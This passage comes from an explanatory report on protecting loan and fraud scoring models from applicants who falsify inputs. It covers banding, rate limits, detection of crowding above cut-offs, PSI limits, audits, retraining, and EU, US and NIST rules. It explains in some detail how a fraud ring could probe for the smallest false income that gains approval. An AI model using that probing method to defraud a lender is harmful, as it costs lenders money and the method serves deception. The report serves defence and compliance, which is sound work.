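Almeida also suggests grouping values into bands. If the lender scores everyone who earns between £30,000 and £40,000 as if they earned £35,000, the refused applicant gains nothing by writing £36,000 instead of £30,000, because the log-odds are −1.35 either way, just short of approval. But an honest applicant with the same history and a salary of £39,000 is also scored at £35,000, and is refused a loan that the exact figure would have secured. Almeida notes that people who work out where the boundaries are can still exploit the bands. Someone on £39,900 needs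 to add only £100 to reach the next band and get approved.

### Slowing down trial and error

Suppose a fraud ring wants to find the smallest false income that will get a typical client approved, and knows it lies between £30,000 and £62,000. By trying the middle of the remaining range each time, the ring can find the figure to the nearest £1,000 in five applications. Almeida gives the example of an insurer that accepts one request per customer a month. A similar limit would lengthen the search from an afternoon to four months, unless the ring used several identities. The lender should also compare each application with earlier ones, since someone who claims an income of £46,000, then £38,000, then £34,000 is probably testing the model.

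A limit does not stop someone who tells a big lie the first time and is not caught. It also makes an honest customer who mistyped a figure wait a month, unless staff can correct the mistake.

Almeida also suggests delaying the answer, for example by telling mortgage applicants the result some hours later even if it is ready at once. The delay makes it harder to connect a change in the data with a change in the decision. However, an attacker who changes one figure at a time and waits for each answer still learns just as much, and every honest applicant has to wait too.

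A company can also reveal less in each answer. After a face-recognition company exposed its data and code, Raff and colleagues suggested that its service should have answered only "match" or "no match". A lender that gives only a decision, without the score, makes its model harder to copy. But a refused customer then can't tell how close they were to approval, and may apply again pointlessly or give up too soon.

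### Holding back money and asking a person

Delaying payment reduces the value of a successful attack. An online marketplace might pay sellers two weeks after each sale, so that buyers of fake goods have time to complain. An honest seller with £10,000 of sales a week would then always be waiting for £20,000. If the seller has to borrow that sum at 10% interest, the delay costs £2,000 a year. A shorter delay for sellers with a long record would cost them less, but would also benefit fraudsters patient enough to build one.

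Companies can send doubtful cases to a person, but a reviewer who sees only the same false form as the model may do no better. Reviewers need evidence that the applicant didn't supply, such as confirmation from the employer. Suppose a review costs £5, one in 100 reviewed applications is manipulated, and each manipulated one would cost the lender £1,000. Reviewing 100 applications costs £500, so reviews save money only if they catch more than half of the manipulated applications. This calculation leaves out delays for the 99 honest applicants and any wrongful refusals among them.

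### Emergency switches

Some attacks need a response within hours. Almeida recommends feature flags, settings that change how a live system behaves without a new software release. A company can use them to tighten the cut-off, switch to a simpler model that doesn't use the vulnerable input, replace that input with a neutral value, or stop taking applications.

A neutral value that makes little difference on average can still greatly affect individual applicants. Suppose the lender discovers a wave of false incomes and temporarily treats everyone as earning £30,000. An applicant with no income, no savings and no missed payments has a 35% chance of default, but the formula now gives 14%, so the lender approves the loan. It also refuses an honest applicant who earns £45,000, has a £1,000 balance and has missed one payment. A fallback model trained without income would be safer, because training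 would have adjusted the weights of the other features, but the lender has to prepare and test it in advance.

### Looking for a crowd just above the cut-off

People who change a costly feature just enough to pass leave a crowd on the approved side of the cut-off. Suppose a lender expects 400 applicants in the band of scores just past the cut-off, and 520 appear. Under a Poisson model, which describes counts of independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count:

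(520 − 400) / √400 = 120 / 20 = 6

An excess of six standard deviations would happen by chance less than once in 100 million such counts.

The lender can estimate the expected number of people just above the cut-off by drawing a smooth curve through the counts in bands further away. If people have moved up from just below the cut-off, the band just below it will also contain fewer people than expected.

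There are innocent reasons for an excess too:

- Applicants may arrive in waves, for instance after an advertisement. If this band's count has usually varied by 40 from week to week, the excess is only three standard deviations.
- People round their incomes. For an applicant with one missed payment and a £1,000 balance, the smallest income that gets the loan is about £35,900, so everyone in that position who honestly writes £36,000 lands just past the cut-off.
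- A lender that tests 50 bands every week makes 2,600 tests a year. With an alarm at three standard deviations, chance alone would set it off three or four times.

A good way to tell whether manipulation or round numbers caused a cluster of values at a cut-off is to see what happens when the cut-off moves. A cluster caused by manipulation will move with it, but one caused by round numbers will stay where it was.

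The test doesn't identify the manipulators. If all 120 extra people changed their data, they make up 23% of the band, so a check of 20 randomly chosen applicants from the band has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The test also misses people who exaggerate far more than they need to. To find them, Almeida recommends monitoring the extremes of each feature as well as its average. If 1% of applicants write £100,000 instead of £30,000, the average income rises by only £700, but the highest incomes change noticeably. He also advises monitoring the raw inputs separately from the features calculated from them, and checking each customer group separately. A jump among people who apply through a web browser can go unnoticed in the overall figures if most applicants use phones.

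### Why the population stability index misses small groups

Many lenders monitor their models with the population stability index, or PSI, which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. The lender divides the scores into bands, often ten that each held a tenth of applicants when it built the model, and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the original share of applicants in band i, and aᵢ is the current share. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change.

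Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants cheat their way from one band into the next. One band falls from 10% to 9.9% and the other rises to 10.1%, so

PSI = 0.001 × ln(0.101 / 0.099) = 0.00002

Chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.00018 between two honest groups of 100,000 applicants, nine times the change caused by the 100 cheats. About 6,500 people would have to make the same move for the PSI to reach 0.1. Yet if the same 100 cheats all landed in a narrow band where the lender expected 400 people, the count would be five standard deviations too high. The PSI can show that a new advertisement has brought in different customers, but it is unsuitable for finding a small group of cheats.

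### Alerts on decisions

Almeida advises companies to base alerts on decisions rather than scores, because attackers want to change the decision. He gives the hypothetical example of a car insurer whose claim approval rate jumps while the average score hardly moves. If 120 of 10,000 applicants each lower their estimated risk by two percentage points, the average falls by only 0.024 percentage points, but the company may approve 120 more people.

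One of his suggested alerts goes off if the rate of denied card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier. This works for a large issuer that normally denies 1,000 purchases in that time, because chance will almost never produce such a fall. An issuer that normally denies 25 would get a false alarm about one time in five, or nearly every day, so it should compare longer periods.

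### Waiting for outcomes and auditing at random

A lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaults, and even then can detect only some kinds of manipulation. If the model gives each of the 520 applicants just past the cut-off a 19.5% chance of default, the lender expects 101 defaults, with a standard deviation of 9. If 120 of them inflated their incomes a little and really have a 24% chance of default, the expected number rises only to 107, too small a change to distinguish from chance. If those 120 are fraudsters who never repay, it rises to 198. Waiting for defaults therefore exposes serious fraud too late to prevent it, and probably never exposes small lies.

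Random audits provide an earlier answer and also give the lender its estimate of the share of cases that are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend them for every company, whether or not it worries about attacks. If a lender audits 500 applications and finds five manipulated, its best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. It can put all three figures into the break-even rule to see whether hardening would be worthwhile. The audit must include applications that look perfect, since successful manipulations will be among them. An audit places the same burden on an honest customer as any other check, but few honest customers are audited.

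### When to retrain

Almeida calls frequent retraining the only sustainable defence for large systems, because each new model can learn from the latest attacks. Raff and colleagues add that even quarterly retraining limits how long an attack keeps working, provided that the model changes enough. But a false income will work on any model that relies heavily on stated income, however new it is. Retraining can also bring back old weaknesses or let in poisoned records. The reason for a change should therefore determine the response:

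| What the company sees | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd just past the cut-off | People adapting to the rule | Check that band, then verify or replace the feature they are changing |
| A shift across all scores | New kinds of customer, or a fault in the data | Find the cause and check that predictions still match outcomes |
| More defaults than predicted in every group | A weaker economy | Retrain on recent cases |
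| More defaults than predicted only where inputs were unverified | False inputs | Verify the inputs, correct the old records, then retrain |
| More manipulation in audits than the break-even rule allows | More attacks, or better detection | Repeat the test attacks and consider hardening |

In the fourth case, the lender should correct the records before it retrains, or the new model will give less weight to honest applicants' income.

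### Giving reasons without giving a recipe

The law often requires lenders to explain a refusal. In the US, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. Applicants can use these reasons to correct errors and improve their position, or to decide what to falsify.

A lender can choose its reasons by comparing the refused applicant with a typical approved one. Suppose the typical one earns £40,000, has a balance of £2,000 and has missed no payments. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's missed payment adds 0.90 to the log-odds of default, the lower income 0.40 and the lower balance 0.25. The main reasons are the missed payment and the income, in that order. This explanation is true, but it doesn't reveal that an income of £35,900 would have been enough.

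The exact income figure would be more useful to an honest applicant who expects a pay rise. Disclosing it is dangerous only if the lender doesn't verify income. If the lender does, an applicant who learns the figure has to earn that much or forge good evidence. Verification therefore lets a lender be more open. Secrecy about an unverified feature protects little, since everybody can guess that a higher income helps. For features that the lender can't verify, disclosure does less harm when the scoring rule allows for people's responses, as the Kenyan experiment found.

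Some lenders may show applicants how each answer affects their chances while they fill in the form. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) places tools that only help applicants in this way outside the EU's strictest rules for credit scoring. However, such a tool creates a security risk because applicants can try different answers to see which ones improve the forecast. A lender that provides one should limit its use and record every draft, so that staff can see whether an applicant kept raising their stated income until the forecast improved.

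### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main robustness requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires measures against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

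A deliberately false income fits the definition of an adversarial example fairly well. Article 15 less clearly covers an applicant who borrows money to raise a bank balance, because that person is using the service as intended and may not be an unauthorised third party. A careful lender would test for both false incomes and balances raised with borrowed money.

The Act also requires the system to record events automatically, and its provider must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must state in the instructions what level of robustness it tested and what foreseeable circumstances could lower it. The people who oversee the system must be able to override its output and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Banks that follow EU rules on internal governance thereby meet most of the Act's requirements for quality management, but not those on risk management,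 monitoring after release or reporting serious incidents.

The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A program that detects forged payslips would qualify, even if the lender uses its output in the credit decision. The hypothetical lender's default model would be high-risk, and would remain so if combined with a fraud detector, as long as the combined system's main purpose was still to judge who will repay. A system that sets prices would fall outside this category unless it also assesses creditworthiness in the same process. These details may change before the guidelines are final.

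The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The previous date was 2 August 2026 (National Law Review). A private lender's system already in use by the new date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining of the same model may not count, but replacing a logistic regression with a foundation model probably would. The amendment doesn't specify which changes are significant, so lenders who rely on this exemption will want legal advice.

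According to the amendment, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. Article 15 sets no minimum for robust accuracy and no perturbation budget, so a company has to justify the values it chooses.

### What US supervisors and NIST recommend

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

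The guidance describes three parts of validation. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, data and assumptions. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes, such as those in products, clients and market conditions. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

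The guidance's sections on testing and monitoring do not mention deliberate manipulation. But a model that relies on stated income assumes that the statements are true, and a validator can challenge that assumption like any other. The guidance doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, so a bank that follows it narrowly might validate the score and never test the hand-written rules around it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

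NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks, is also voluntary. It divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. A company can use these categories to check its threat model for obvious gaps, but not to certify a model.

None of these texts sets a pass mark. The table suggests evidence that would answer each of them directly.

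| Source | Status | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for credit scoring of individuals from 2 December 2027 | The threat model, the report on test attacks, the controls on training data, and a rehearsed plan for responding to an attack |
| AI Act, logs and oversight | The same | Logs that link each decision to its inputs and model version, and records of how often reviewers overrule the model and why |
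| SR 26-2 | Guidance for larger US banks, not enforceable | An independent review of which inputs the bank takes on trust, a comparison of predicted and actual defaults near the cut-off, and alarm thresholds with an action for each |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | For each type of attack, a test result or a written reason for not testing |

A single file can serve all four purposes if it shows what happened after each test. A report that 60 of 400 refused applicants could have gained approval by spending less than £50 is evidence of a weakness. The lender also needs a record of who decided what to do about it, and the result of repeating the test afterwards.
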